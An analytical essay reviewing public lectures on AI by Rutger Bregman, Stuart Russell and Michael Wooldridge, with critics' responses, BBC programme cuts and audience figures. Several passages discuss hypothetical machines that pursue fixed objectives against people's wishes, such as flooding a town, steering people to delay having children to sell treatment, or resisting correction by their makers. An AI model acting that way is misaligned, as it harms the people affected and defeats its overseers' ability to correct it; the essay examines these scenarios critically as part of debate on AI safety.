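The hosts give a long second-hand account of the fourth lecture in the Corporations and Society Initiative's *Rutger Bregman on Fighting For Humanity In the Age of the Machine*. Bregman's *Tempering the power of the machine*, a newspaper extract from the lectures, gives part of the argument in his own words.

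At 15, Bregman decided that free will couldn't exist, because genes, upbringing and circumstances determined every choice. A pastor's son, he discovered Darwin at 18 and lost his faith. At university he chose Bertrand Russell as his intellectual hero, admiring his pacifism in the First World War and his campaign against nuclear weapons. Bregman had never heard of the Reith Lectures when the BBC invited him to give them, and he was surprised to learn that Russell had given the first ones.

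Bregman organised the rest of the lecture around five questions that religions try to answer. His answer to who people are was that they are a species that succeeded by cooperating. His answer to where they came from was that they lived as fairly equal hunter-gatherers until farming brought hierarchy and war. The writer Jared Diamond has called farming the worst mistake in the history of the human race. Bregman brought up AI when he asked where people are going, because he thought it might be another mistake of that kind. The comparison is apt in at least one way, because nobody decided on farming as a whole, and once it was feeding a larger population, there was no easy way back.

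#### What Bregman said about existential risk

Bregman said that a revolutionary technology was once again "threatening our very existence", as the atomic bomb had been when Bertrand Russell gave his lectures. He said that people were, for the first time, building machines that might match or surpass their own intelligence. In the extract, he called these machines "alien minds" that people do not understand and may not be able to control, and said that companies summon them more than they design them.

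This is a fair statement of the control problem, but Bregman does not explain in either text why a machine would act against people. Stuart Russell had spent much of his first lecture on that question. Wooldridge said that nobody had ever given him a plausible scenario, and Bregman does not give one either. Bregman mentioned that some technology bosses think AI may be the last invention people make, and perhaps he assumed that his audience had heard the reasoning elsewhere.

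Bregman thought people might also lose control of themselves, and most of his evidence concerned social media. Literacy and numeracy scores were falling, he wrote, and teenage depression was rising. American teenagers spent 70 per cent less time hosting or attending parties than in 2003. People on Instagram spent more than 90 per cent of their time watching videos from people they didn't know. He expected AI companions and made-to-order pornography to go further and reshape what people desire, and he thought AI could become for relationships what junk food is for nourishment.

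The figure about parties is striking, but it compares only two dates. Much changed for American teenagers in those two decades, and some of the fall may have come before most of them had smartphones. Even if social media caused all of it, that would be evidence that technology companies can sell something harmful to an entire generation, but very little evidence about whether anyone can control a superintelligent machine.

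#### The temperance movement as a model

When he asked how people should live, Bregman turned to temperance, the nineteenth-century campaign against alcohol. Drink then had no warning labels, age restrictions or limits on advertising. People spent their wages on it, and violence and neglect tore families apart. Women and workers led the campaign, and many campaigners also opposed slavery or wanted votes for women. They saw addiction as losing the power to choose, and they demanded higher taxes, stricter licensing and even total prohibition.

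Bregman argued that apps built to hold people's attention take away choice in a similar way, and that AI would make them far better at it. "You're awakening a dragon," he warned Silicon Valley. He thought the movement to ban phones in schools was only the beginning, and he cited polls in which people wanted more regulation by three to one. Such polls are better evidence that politicians could regulate AI without losing votes than that a mass movement is coming, because telling a pollster you want more regulation takes much less effort than marching for it.

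Bregman's choice of precedent is awkward in one respect, because the United States prohibited alcohol in 1920 but repealed the ban in 1933. In the extract, he uses the constitutional amendment behind the ban to show how powerful the campaigners became, and he leaves out the repeal. Licensing and taxes on drink have lasted much better and are closer to what he wants for technology.

The discussion of addiction also raises the problem of free will that troubled Bregman at 15. If nobody chooses freely, an app can't take that freedom away. In the hosts' account, Bregman doesn't resolve this. He ended by recommending that people see others as products of their histories and treat them with understanding, but see themselves as able to act and therefore responsible. This somewhat avoids the philosophical question, but it is a workable rule for someone who wants to start a movement.

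The BBC says Anita Anand chaired questions from the audience, but the hosts' account covers only her introduction and the lecture. In January 2026 the Canadian broadcaster CBC ran the lecture on its programme *Ideas*, under the title *Why AI needs limits so humans can flourish*. The BBC's title had mentioned only "the Machine", so the Canadian producers seem to have thought naming AI would attract listeners.

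### A moral movement or a new design

Bregman and Stuart Russell both criticised software for changing what people want, but they explained it differently. Russell blamed a badly chosen objective and thought the companies might not have intended the results. Bregman described an addiction industry that makes money from human weakness, with software that works much as its owners would wish.

The remedy depends on which of them is right. If the fault is in the objective, engineers need a better way to build machines, such as the design Stuart Russell proposed. If the fault is in the business, companies would not use that design even if their engineers had it, because a program that served people's considered preferences might hold their attention for much less of the day. The financial interest in safety that Russell was counting on is more plausible for disasters that end in large payouts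 than for a product that does slow harm and sells well.

A movement can put pressure on companies, but it has to know what to ask for. Temperance campaigners wanted people to drink less. Taxes, age limits and advertising restrictions might reduce the harm from AI companions in the same way, because that harm depends on how much people use them. The same measures would do little about a machine that escapes control. While giving up drink at least protected people from their own drinking, giving up chatbots offers no protection from a superintelligent machine built by somebody else, possibly in another country.

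Bregman's other precedent fits that danger better. He recalled that Bertrand Russell had led mass protests against the nuclear arms race, and he predicted similar resistance to an AI arms race. The nuclear protesters wanted governments to restrain themselves and one another, as Stuart Russell did for autonomous weapons. Stuart Russell could say that inspectors should look for drone factories, but Bregman didn't say what they should look for with AI in general. A movement that persuaded governments to negotiate would soon need to specify this.

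He also aimed his appeal at a narrower group than the phrase "mass resistance" suggests. According to the BBC, he urged privileged people to take an active part in shaping the future, and he believed that a small group of citizens could start a much larger movement. Students at a leading business school, some of whom will presumably work for the companies he was criticising, were a sensible audience for this appeal.

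Bregman said much less than Stuart Russell about what people might gain from AI. This is a little surprising, because in his first book, *Utopia for Realists*, he had imagined a 15-hour working week and a basic income for all. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Can AI Lead Us to the Good Life?* (2025), which introduces an interview with him from the week after the Stanford recording, says AI makes this vision look increasingly possible. It also raises the question of whether building a technology that could save the world or destroy it is a moral pursuit.

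Bregman may since have become more worried about people who don't take AI seriously. Van der Schee's blog post *Why smart people get AI wrong* (2026) quotes him as saying that denial about AI is now a problem of the left, as climate denial was a problem of the right twenty years ago. If the quotation is accurate, he thought many of the people most likely to join a campaign against big technology companies were underestimating AI.

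### The 2026 lectures and the cuts at Radio 4

For 2026 the BBC chose the writer Robert Macfarlane to give the Reith Lectures on nature, and the Royal Institution chose the physicist Jim Al-Khalili to give the Christmas Lectures on the subject of time. Both series normally change subject every year, and AI had plenty of airtime elsewhere, so these choices are weak evidence that interest in AI had fallen. In January, Radio 4's *Rethink* devoted one of its four programmes to what AI is for. The Open University's *Rethink returns with a new series on society, technology and change* lists the other subjects as middle age, urban regeneration and authenticity.

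In October, BBC Two showed a documentary by Hannah Fry, who had co-presented the companion series to Stuart Russell's lectures. The Irish Times reviewed it in *The Future with Hannah Fry on BBC Two* (2026), under a headline about whether AI could do to people what people did to gorillas by putting them in zoos. Russell had made a similar comparison in *Human Compatible*, pointing out that gorillas' survival now depends on what a more intelligent species decides.

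Meanwhile, the BBC was cutting weekly programmes that discuss ideas. In June 2026 it announced 550 job losses as part of a plan to save £500 million. Jamie Medhurst, a professor at Aberystwyth University, wrote in *BBC to cut 550 jobs across news and radio* (2026) that Radio 4's listeners tend to be older and to want in-depth analysis, and that studies have found them to be among the most civically engaged. He therefore thought it risky to anger them by ending programmes they cherish.

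The BBC announced more cuts on 8 October. It will reduce its budget for speech radio and its audio app, BBC Sounds, by at least 10 per cent, according to RadioToday's *Cuts announced for several BBC Radio 4 programmes* (2026). From April 2027 it will end several programmes, including *Thinking Allowed*, which covers social research, and *Free Thinking*, a discussion programme about ideas. The Reith Lectures were not on the list. The BBC will also extend *In Our Time* and *Start the Week* to an hour each, partly to give more time to technology, which partly offsets the loss. Jonathan Wall, the director of BBC Sounds, said the decisions were "not based on cost alone". The BBC wants new programmes that work on demand as well as on air, because audiences are moving to podcasts.

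The programmes the BBC is ending include one specifically about AI, Radio 4's *The Artificial Human*. In it, Aleks Krotoski and Kevin Fong set out to answer the public's questions, such as whether AI is smarter than they are and whether it will save their lives or make them its slaves. The second question is close to how a worried listener might describe the control problem. People who attend a Reith Lecture can ask the lecturer about AI only in a year when the subject comes up, and only if the chair, Anita Anand, picks them.

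Academics who had made their names on air reacted angrily to the cancellations, which they regarded as a huge blow to younger scholars who want to reach the public, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Grotesque’ cull of BBC shows axes launchpad for public academics* (2026). They are not neutral, but they know how an academic learns to broadcast. The BBC failed to find a Reith lecturer in 1992, and a scholar who has never been on the radio is a risky choice for four hours of broadcasts. Closing the smaller programmes could leave the BBC with fewer people to choose from over ten or twenty years.

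RadioToday's *BBC Radio 4 Extra to close as a broadcast service* (2026) reported that on 20 October the BBC also said it would close Radio 4 Extra as a broadcast station and keep its programmes on BBC Sounds. The director-general, Matt Brittin, confirmed the closure in December in an interview with Loxley (*BBC director-general Matt Brittin confirms Radio 4 Extra closure remains on track*, 2026). Moving programmes to an app changes who comes across them, because listeners have to choose what to play. Someone who leaves the radio on after the news may hear an hour about AI that they would never have looked for.

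## What critics wrote about the lectures

Critics wrote a good deal about Russell's Reith Lectures and almost nothing about Wooldridge's Christmas Lectures. Russell's reviewers mostly found him clear and worth hearing. Those who wrote at greater length doubted that general-purpose AI was a coherent goal or that a brilliant machine would act as stupidly as he feared, and several asked who would control it.

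### The radio reviews

The New Statesman called the lectures "funny, accessible and deeply terrifying". Its review appeared in the issue dated 1 December 2021, the day of the first broadcast, and looked ahead to the other three programmes, so the praise applies only to the London lecture. The reviewer retold Russell's account of social media with approval and disputed none of it.

The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, treated the same lecture lightly. Its columnist was relieved to hear that general-purpose AI was a long way off, but less reassured by Russell's story about nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about this in the Times the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell concluded that it is foolish to bet against human ingenuity. The columnist agreed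 but doubted that politicians would prepare for anything, because the prime minister, Boris Johnson, had just talked about Peppa Pig in a speech to business leaders.

Russell exaggerated when he said that the problem of atomic energy went from impossible to essentially solved in less than 24 hours. Szilard did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction. Scientists discovered nuclear fission only in 1938, and the first reactor ran in 1942, nine years after Szilard's walk. The story is a good warning against trusting an expert who calls something impossible, but anyone following the research would have had those nine years to prepare.

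The reviewer in the Church Times' *Radio review* (2021) had also been listening to a series about people who look for sperm donors online. Russell had quoted the early AI researchers' definition, in which people are intelligent to the extent that their actions achieve their objectives. The reviewer thought the reverse might also be true, that people are stupid to the extent that they will do anything to achieve their objectives, which would make single-minded machines similar to the people who build them.

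Russell would probably accept some of this. According to World Socialism, he mentioned in the first lecture that people have called corporations profit-maximising algorithms. But a couple desperate for a baby also want other things, and they get tired, run out of money and have friends who can talk them out of a bad idea. A machine with a fixed objective and enough power has nothing comparable to slow it down.

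These three reviewers wrote about the first lecture, before Russell had broadcast his remedy. Their reviews are decent evidence that a listener with no training in AI could follow and enjoy the lecture, though professional critics may be better listeners than most. None mentioned changing their mind. The longer commentaries came mainly from people with a subject of their own, such as internet policy, cyber warfare or Jewish thought, who tended to find that Russell had neglected it. They may well be right, but the number of objections would mostly reflect who chose to write.

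### Philip Ball on general intelligence

Philip Ball, who was in the audience in London, reviewed the lectures for Prospect. He thought Russell avoided both complacency and doom. His main doubt was about the goal of general-purpose AI, which Russell had said would have all the knowledge and skills of the human race and more. Ball thought this made a mind sound like a set of modules that engineers can add or leave out, and no known mind is like that. He suggested that a machine might need a copy of the whole human mind, including feelings and possibly consciousness, to have all human abilities. People would then owe it moral consideration, which Ball saw as an unnecessary burden. He cited the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people want tools from AI, not imitation humans. He also asked why one machine should do all the jobs Russell had listed, such as designing bridges, cooking dinner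 for a hundred guests and teaching a child to read.

Russell had already admitted that the idea of generality needed work. In a podcast debate with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (Future of Life Institute, 2020), he said that most definitions are circular, because they call humans general for being able to do everything humans can do. He suggested starting instead from a problem that machines already handle better than people, such as the board game Go, and asking what makes it easier than real life.

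A Go player can see the whole board and knows all the rules. A game lasts a couple of hundred moves, with a couple of hundred legal options for each. In life, much of what matters is hidden, and people have to learn the rules along the way. A person has about 600 muscles and could in principle move each of them ten times a second, which makes 6,000 small choices a second, or about 190 billion a year. Researchers can remove Go's simplifications and try to keep the quality of the decisions. Generality then becomes a matter of degree, and nobody has to list human talents first.

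This is a fair answer to the charge of incoherence. It leaves open whether a machine without feelings could surpass people at everything, and neither Ball nor Russell had evidence about that. But Russell's argument doesn't require a machine that does. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on a chapter of *Human Compatible*, Russell responded to the writer Kevin Kelly, who had argued that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, but that this has not helped them much.

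One of Russell's examples from the podcast suggests why anyone would want a single machine. Suppose a digital assistant receives a message that Johnny is in hospital with a broken arm. A useful response depends on whether Johnny is the owner's son, great-grandfather or cat, and whether he lives in the same house or on another continent. Even a modest job can therefore require broad knowledge, and a company that sells assistants will keep adding more of it, though the assistant still wouldn't need to design bridges. Ball's question could be good safety advice, because narrow tools are easier to test and have less opportunity to get out of control, but it is difficult to get companies to take that advice when the broader product sells better.

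### Pinker's objection and Russell's reply

Ball also quoted an objection of Pinker's. In a 2019 essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker discussed stories in which a machine follows an instruction too literally, such as an AI that is told to maintain the water level behind a dam and floods a town. He called these stories self-refuting because they require engineers who are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but would give it control of the world without testing it, and a machine that can work out how to rewire brains but makes elementary blunders about what people meant. Pinker argued that the ability to balance conflicting goals is intelligence itself, not an extra that engineers might forget to install.

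Ball didn't think Pinker was necessarily right, but he thought the objection forced people to ask whether a machine that ignores others' needs is so clever. He didn't mention that Russell had been answering such objections in print since 2019.

#### Would a brilliant machine make such a blunder?

Russell replied that flooding the town need not be a blunder. The machine may correctly predict that the residents will object, but if its objective covers only the water level, their objections give it no reason to stop. Improving a machine's ability to reach goals does not change which goals it has. In the article, Russell compared this with a self-driving car, which does not start to reject addresses divisible by 17 as it becomes a better driver.

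Pinker relies on the same distinction elsewhere in his essay, when he dismisses the fear that intelligent machines will want to dominate people by arguing that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". That is a good reason not to expect ambition from a clever machine, but it is an equally good reason not to expect consideration, so this part of his objection fails by his own reasoning.

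His better argument, in the same passage, is that intelligence includes understanding what a speaker intends. A machine that takes instructions in ordinary language must learn that "keep the water at this level" does not mean "whatever the consequences". This makes the crudest stories less likely, but designers still have to build the machine so that it acts on what it understands.

In the Future of Life Institute debate, Pinker said that nobody builds even a stupid device with a single goal, and gave the example of a car, which has brakes, a silencer and a catalytic converter as well as an engine. Russell called the difference between one goal and many a red herring, because a machine with several goals must trade them off, which produces a single ranking of possible futures. He said the trouble comes from whatever the ranking leaves out. For example, lists of human values never include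 the colour of the sky, because nobody is proposing to change it, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

Suppose, for example, that a town asks a machine to divide £100 million among its services to get the best exam results and the longest lives. Schools and hospitals improve these figures, but parks do not. The best plan spends nothing on parks, even if the machine has read thousands of letters from people who love them. If the town adds parks to its goals, the parks will get money, but libraries may still get nothing. Russell said that, under fairly general conditions, such a machine will push the things its designers left out to extreme values.

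Pinker's own example is the catalytic converter, which manufacturers did not routinely fit until cars had been on the road for most of a century. As Russell would expect, the designers had left clean air out of the objective. Society eventually noticed and made them include it, as Pinker would expect, and it could do so because cars could not prevent anyone from regulating them.

#### Would engineers be so careless?

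Pinker's objection also relies on people testing the machines, but Russell replied that testing is weaker than Pinker supposes. Intel tested the arithmetic of its Pentium chip with billions of examples and still missed a fault that made some answers wrong. Testing a machine more capable than people would be much harder, because the tests would have to cover all the ways it might use the world to reach its goal.

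Russell also described an exchange on Facebook with Yann LeCun, then the company's head of AI research. LeCun had said that someone would have to be extremely stupid to put the wrong objective into a powerful system and deploy it globally. Russell gave maximising clicks as an example. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped doing that years ago and, when Russell asked why, said it was the wrong objective.

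This is a very good answer to the claim that sensible companies don't make such mistakes. It also partly supports Pinker, since Facebook did find the mistake and change the objective. But Facebook could do this because the program had no way to resist, and Russell's warning is about machines that could resist.

Prospect included another example that doesn't require superintelligence. Iyad Rahwan, who directs a research centre on humans and machines in Berlin, told Ball to imagine asking a machine to sell more fertility treatment. It might learn to encourage people to put off having children, so that more of them need help later. Rahwan said only a villain would think of that, but the people who built the machine might not know it was happening. This example is more worrying than a universe full of paperclips because a company could already give a machine that instruction.

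#### Do warnings do more harm than good?

Pinker trusted what he called the culture of safety. Deaths in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, and he saw no reason for engineers to abandon their safety habits when they build AI. Russell replied that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out how things might fail, which he thought he was doing.

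The Day's arguments for and against Russell included the harsher complaint that his "doom-mongering" was holding back AI that could transform billions of lives. Russell's standard answer is that nobody accuses nuclear safety engineers of being against electricity. He argued that accidents are what deprive people of a technology's benefits. From 1991 to 2010, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the annual rate just before the Chernobyl disaster.

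Pinker drew the opposite lesson from nuclear power. He blamed irrational fear, pointing out that the accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody and that giving up nuclear power made climate change harder to deal with. They could both be right, since accidents frighten people and people can overreact. For AI, their disagreement matters only if warnings can frighten people away without an accident. Russell's warnings had evidently not deterred investors much, since by his estimate they were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI.

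Pinker also objected to multiplying a tiny probability of extinction by an almost infinite loss. By that reasoning, he said, people should take precautions against toxic killer gerbils. Russell asked whether Pinker would still say so if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year breeding them.

Pinker and Russell ended up closer to agreement than their exchanges suggest. Pinker conceded that he might have overestimated AI researchers' common sense. Russell, whose lectures one critic found deeply terrifying, said he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, followed by strict limits on development if nobody could find a remedy.

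### Which people would be in control?

David Souter, commenting on the series for APC, was glad that someone was asking such large questions but found the answers optimistic. He thought it rash to compare present AI with an imagined general-purpose AI while ignoring the years in between. Decisions made in those years, including decisions not to regulate, limit what people can do later. For example, if a council uses software to replace the staff who assess benefit claims, it will find it hard to go back once those people have left.

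This criticism of the series is only partly fair, since Russell spoke at length about social media, weapons and work, and Souter used the weapons to show why the short term matters. But Souter also asked whether governments would use AI to improve public services or to make them cheaper, and how that choice would affect inequality. That subject affects many people long before anyone builds a superintelligent machine, and it is missing from World Socialism's summary of the four lectures.

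Souter next asked who decides. He thought films about rogue machines distract people from the relationship between machines and their users, and from whether governments, companies or citizens will get their way. Russell disliked the films too. He said it was silly to blame corporations because "we're the ones who wrote the rules", and that people should change the rules. Souter's question applies to that "we", because most of the world's people had no part in writing the rules for American or Chinese technology companies.

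Souter doubted that governments would cooperate as readily as Russell hoped, mainly because the United States and China were competing to lead in AI. The best reply is that a machine nobody can control is as dangerous to the country that builds it as to its rival, so both gain from an agreement. This reply works if both governments believe it, but a government that expects to control its own machines and doubts that its rival will keep a promise still has a reason to keep developing them. Russell's proposal for safer machines does not solve that problem by itself, and he never suggested it would.

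Souter also pointed out that most countries of the global South have little say in how new technology is managed. In the podcast with Pinker, Russell said that some African countries spend less than $10 a person on health each year, and that a whole national health budget might be enough to train one neurosurgeon in the United States. He said AI could make such services almost free, much as a trip to Australia, once a dangerous expedition, can now be booked by phone. That would be an enormous benefit, but it would also leave poorer countries dependent on machines designed by richer ones, and Souter was asking more about power than about living standards.

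Other commentators asked whose values AI would follow. Dr Bor, who has written a book on Judaism and AI, wrote in *When machines outsmart humans* (The Jewish Chronicle, 2021) that values conflict, change over time and differ between societies, so it is hard to say which ones AI should reflect. He added that an AI told to end suffering might end humanity. He wanted religious traditions to contribute, and argued that intelligence includes abilities beyond achieving objectives, such as coping with failure or feeling another person's pain.

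Russell's proposal would count a religious person's preferences the same as anyone else's. Bor might reply that a tradition is more than the sum of its members' preferences, and that studying what people do is a poor way to learn what they think they ought to do. Bor's point about the definition of intelligence is less damaging. Russell needed a definition that described what AI researchers were building, and a machine that is very good at achieving objectives can be dangerous whether or not it deserves to be called intelligent.

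Adrian Hilton, who directs an AI institute at the University of Surrey, complained that the third lecture, given in Edinburgh, "carried the implied assumption that we will lose control to machines". He said in the University of Surrey's *Teamwork between people and machines crucial to future of AI* (2021) that people have the power and the duty to design AI that leaves decisions about human values to humans. Russell thought so too, and predicted a loss of control if researchers kept to the standard model. Hilton commented on the day the third lecture was broadcast, a week before Russell devoted the fourth and final lecture to changing that model.

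His colleague Iis Tussyadiah accepted more of what Russell had said about work. She expected abundant leisure, with people still in demand for jobs that depend on emotional and social relations. Ball thought it historically illiterate to expect AI simply to bring mass unemployment or total leisure. He argued that factories and cars, besides taking over existing tasks, changed where people lived and how they dealt with one another. This is a good reason to distrust detailed forecasts, including Russell's, though it doesn't show that there will be enough jobs.

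### A one-sided lecture on war

Keith Scott of De Montfort University made the sharpest criticism of the choice of Russell as speaker, in a conference paper on the Manchester lecture. Scott considered Russell extremely well informed but not neutral, since he had campaigned against autonomous weapons and helped make *Slaughterbots*. Scott argued that by giving Russell the platform, the BBC made him the expert voice on the subject and made other positions less prominent. The questions afterwards gave an impression of open debate, although Russell spoke for 42 minutes and 41 seconds, almost 74 per cent of the programme.

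Scott's own timings soften this a little. Ten audience members spoke, for a total of just over seven minutes. About two-thirds of that time went to three people who worked in defence, at the Ministry of Defence, the government's defence laboratory and Fujitsu. The BBC evidently wanted listeners to hear from people who knew the military side. But a minute or two each is little time to answer a lecture, and Scott noted that listeners could not know what the editors had cut.

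Scott also thought the title misleading. The BBC promised a lecture on AI in warfare, but Russell gave one on why autonomous weapons are bad. According to Scott, armies are more likely to use AI for supplies, maintenance and sorting information. Combat troops made up 28 per cent of the American army in 1918 but, by his figures, only 11 per cent of the force in Iraq in 2005, so most of the work AI might take over is behind the lines. He is right that listeners heard little about this, but Russell was warning about the most dangerous use of AI, which need not be the most common.

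Scott argued that AI was not ready for combat, quoting a defence journalist who said it copes badly with mud, ditches and uncertainty. In the same passage, the journalist said that drones in empty air face a much simpler problem than robots on the ground. That supports Russell's case, because the weapon he fears is a small drone.

Scott called it arguably naive to stop all research on autonomous weapons when adversaries would carry on. A country that stopped alone would be taking a risk, but Russell wanted a treaty that would also bind adversaries, and the ban he proposed was narrower than the one Scott criticized. Whether enough governments would sign and obey such a treaty is a serious question.

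### The missing reviews of the Christmas Lectures

Newspapers seem to have published listings and previews of Wooldridge's series but few, if any, proper reviews. BBC Science Focus interviewed him beforehand, and the praise in the Royal Institution's announcement came from the organisers and the BBC, who had an interest in promoting the series.

AI researchers did not add much. Smith, an editor at a website on AI research, described the liquid-filled neuron and the dog and told readers where to watch, but gave no opinion. AISB, an AI research society, wrote in *Prof Mike Wooldridge’s Royal Institution Christmas Lecture* that seeing him live was "probably a great way to wrap up the year", which is friendly but doesn't sound like it came from someone who was there.

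Critics praised Russell for being clear, funny and serious about a large question. They faulted him for a vague goal, too much faith in governments and doing most of the talking. Reviewers of Wooldridge's lectures highlighted his demonstrations, and nobody seems to have criticized him in print. This doesn't prove that his lectures were better. Russell's supporters, for example, could have complained about how little time Wooldridge gave to machines escaping control.

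Scott's complaint about Russell would have been harder to make against Wooldridge, who shared his last programme with ten guests, including Russell. But ten guests in under an hour cannot develop much of an argument for a reviewer to disagree with. The timing can't have helped either, because Radio 4 spread Russell's lectures over four weeks, giving columnists time to reply, while BBC Four showed all of Wooldridge's on three evenings just after Christmas, when many columnists were presumably on holiday.

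## Audience figures, listeners' comments and experiments on persuasion

Despite the lack of newspaper reviews, Wooldridge's three lectures had 1.6 million viewers in their first month on BBC Four and iPlayer, the BBC's streaming service, according to the Royal Institution's *Impact report 2023-24* (2024). The series came second among BBC Four's factual programmes that year. Russell's audience may have been larger, but there seems to be no published figure with a stated method.

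### Viewers and listeners

When the Royal Institution announced Wooldridge's series, it said that the Christmas Lectures got 3 million views a year on BBC Four and iPlayer. That figure probably comes from the previous year, when 2.9 million people watched Sue Black's lectures on forensic science within 30 days, according to the Royal Institution's *Our impact 2022-23*. Only Jonathan Van-Tam's 2021 series, on Covid, had done better in the past decade. Wooldridge's audience was about 45 per cent smaller than Black's, although AI had been in the news all year.

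The announcement gave a figure for views and the later reports gave one for viewers, but the Royal Institution defined neither term. Someone who watched all three of Wooldridge's lectures might have been counted once or three times. If the 1.6 million is the sum of three roughly equal audiences, each lecture had about 530,000 viewers, and the number of different people who watched could be only slightly higher than 530,000.

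The announcement also mentioned 60,000 students taking part in "related Ri activities". These students are not an extra audience for the lectures. The Royal Institution sends presenters into schools to give demonstrations, such as lighting up gherkins and exploding gases, and by its own count this programme reached 79,000 students in 2022-23. Those students may not have seen a Christmas Lecture. The television figures also leave out some people who saw a lecture. The University of Edinburgh's *Royal Institution Christmas Lecture livestream* (2023) invited 11- to 17-year-olds to watch the filming of Wooldridge's first lecture for free, two weeks before the broadcast.

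YouTube adds viewers abroad. The Royal Institution's *Resources for teachers from the 2023 CHRISTMAS LECTURES* directs people in Britain to iPlayer and everyone else to YouTube. The 46 million YouTube views in the 2023-24 report are for all the channel's talks and clips. The count for Wooldridge's second lecture would also be misleading, because the Royal Institution had to upload the video again after the original froze. One of the channel's short clips, "How to fool ChatGPT", had more than 10 million views in 2022-23, over six times Wooldridge's television audience, but a short clip takes much less time to watch than three lectures.

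The 1.6 million may have included few teenagers who weren't already keen on science. In *Transforming tradition*, Sardo, Little and Fogg-Rogers (2021) evaluated the 2018 series for UWE Bristol and surveyed 420 science enthusiasts, recruited largely through social media, a mailing list and emails to students. Of the 354 who answered the general survey, most of whom had a scientific training or career, 56 per cent watched every year. But of the 66 students, 73 per cent had never seen the lectures and didn't know they existed. The student sample is small and from one university, but these were young people studying science, engineering or health, and most were only a little older than the target audience.

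The audience for the Reith Lectures is harder to measure. In *CHAI Progress Report*, an account of his Berkeley centre's work, Russell (2022) put his audience on Radio 4 and the World Service "in the tens of millions", which implies at least 20 million, but gave no method. According to RAJAR, which measures British radio audiences, 49.5 million people aged 15 or over listened to some radio each week at the end of 2021. If Russell's listeners had all been in Britain, they would have made up at least two in five of those people, which isn't credible for a talk on Radio 4. Even *In Our Time*, one of the station's most popular programmes, has an audience of just over 2 million, according to Penguin's *In Our Time* (2024).

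Nearly all of the tens of millions must therefore have been World Service listeners abroad, unless the number describes the usual audience of the two stations rather than the audience for the lectures. RAJAR counts someone as a weekly listener to a station after five minutes, so a person who heard the end of the news and switched off as Anita Anand introduced Russell would count towards Radio 4's audience that week. Two million is a more realistic guess for Russell's British audience, though it comes from another programme and could be far from the true figure.

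### What listeners wrote

On the day of Russell's first broadcast, Willard McCarty, an emeritus professor at King's College London, wrote about it to Humanist, an email discussion group on the digital humanities that he edits. Russell had said that AI researchers borrowed their definition of intelligence, as the ability to achieve objectives, from a definition of human intelligence widely accepted in the 1950s. Russell had given no source, so McCarty (2021), in *Russell on "Living with artificial intelligence"*, asked whether anyone recognised this definition. He suspected that people had instead redefined human intelligence in terms of a machine's. He thought accepting this redefinition was the greatest of the dangers Russell had hinted at.

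McCarty complained that Russell's definition excludes many kinds of intelligence that people treasure. He took it to mean that an intelligent person must have objectives, presumably know what they are, and have a realistic chance of achieving them. Russell's definition doesn't require people to know their objectives, and he assumed in his later lectures that they often don't. The point about realistic chances is stronger, because a scientist who spends forty years failing to cure a disease would seem less intelligent than one who picks easy problems. Russell could reply that the comparison is fair only between people with the same objective, but he couldn't then say that one scientist had chosen a better problem than the other.

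McCarty's history is harder to defend. Economists and mathematicians described people as maximisers of utility well before anyone built a computer, so the idea didn't start with machines. But they offered it as an account of rational choice, not a definition of intelligence. None of the three replies supplied the source McCarty had asked for.

Schaffer (2021) replied the next day that he had just used a drill press, a machine whose action is likely to achieve the objective of making a hole in a piece of wood, and asked whether it was intelligent. The joke exposes a gap in the sentence McCarty had quoted, which doesn't mention choosing between actions. A drill press would keep turning if someone took the wood away, whereas even a thermostat does different things at different temperatures.

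Rovira (2021) agreed with Schaffer and added that machines have only the objectives people give them, so people were panicking over nothing. Russell had said much the same about objectives in the lecture, but he thought the trouble began there. According to World Socialism, he described the standard model as feeding objectives into machines that have none of their own. Lana was reminded of the philosopher Luciano Floridi's point that a dishwasher can clean dishes better than a person without any intelligence. That is a good argument against admiring machines too much, but it does little to answer worries about what machines do.

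In their replies, Schaffer, Rovira and Lana discussed only the few sentences that McCarty had copied out from the lecture, and quite possibly none of them had heard Russell.

#### A misdated quotation

In January 2022, Richard Fitton, a retired family doctor, posted notes on the lectures to HIFA, a forum on health information. Fitton (2022), in *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, quoted Turing's remark that people should expect machines to take control, but misdated it to 1936, when Turing was in his early twenties. Turing said this in his 1951 Manchester lecture, when he was 38. The mistake is understandable, since Turing's paper on what a machine can compute dates from 1936.

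Fitton also ran Turing's words and Russell's definition of intelligence together as one continuous quotation, and dated the December broadcasts to January. Anyone who had read McCarty's question and then found Fitton's post would have thought it answered the question, and that Turing had written the definition fifteen years before he gave the lecture.

Fitton was far more accurate about the argument. He gave Russell's three principles almost word for word, kept the idea that machines must know they don't know the true objective, and picked out an exchange about whether AI laboratories should employ a philosopher or ethicist. He probably copied these passages from the transcripts the BBC had put online, because they closely match complete sentences there. If so, his errors come from cutting and pasting, and are little evidence that listeners remember the ideas but forget the names and dates.

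#### Companies and campaigners

*Guilty* (2021), a post by the business group Tomorrow's Company, retold the story of Midas and added the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted brooms fetch water until he is drowning in it. It concluded that the real enemy was companies that maximise one thing when they should balance several. The post was harsher on companies than the socialist publication World Socialism, which had also picked out Russell's remarks about corporations in his lecture about machines. Russell himself thought it silly to blame corporations.

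Most comments on Bregman's series did not discuss his AI lecture. In *Reith Lectures 2025* (2025), a thread on the Christian discussion site Ship of Fools, someone who had read the first lecture but not heard it complained that Bregman had left out how social media algorithms reinforce people's opinions. Another contributor called this true and terrifying. One person later criticised the second lecture, mainly for giving white campaigners too much credit for abolishing the slave trade, but nobody replied. Nobody in the thread discussed the fourth lecture, which dealt with the technology they had complained about.

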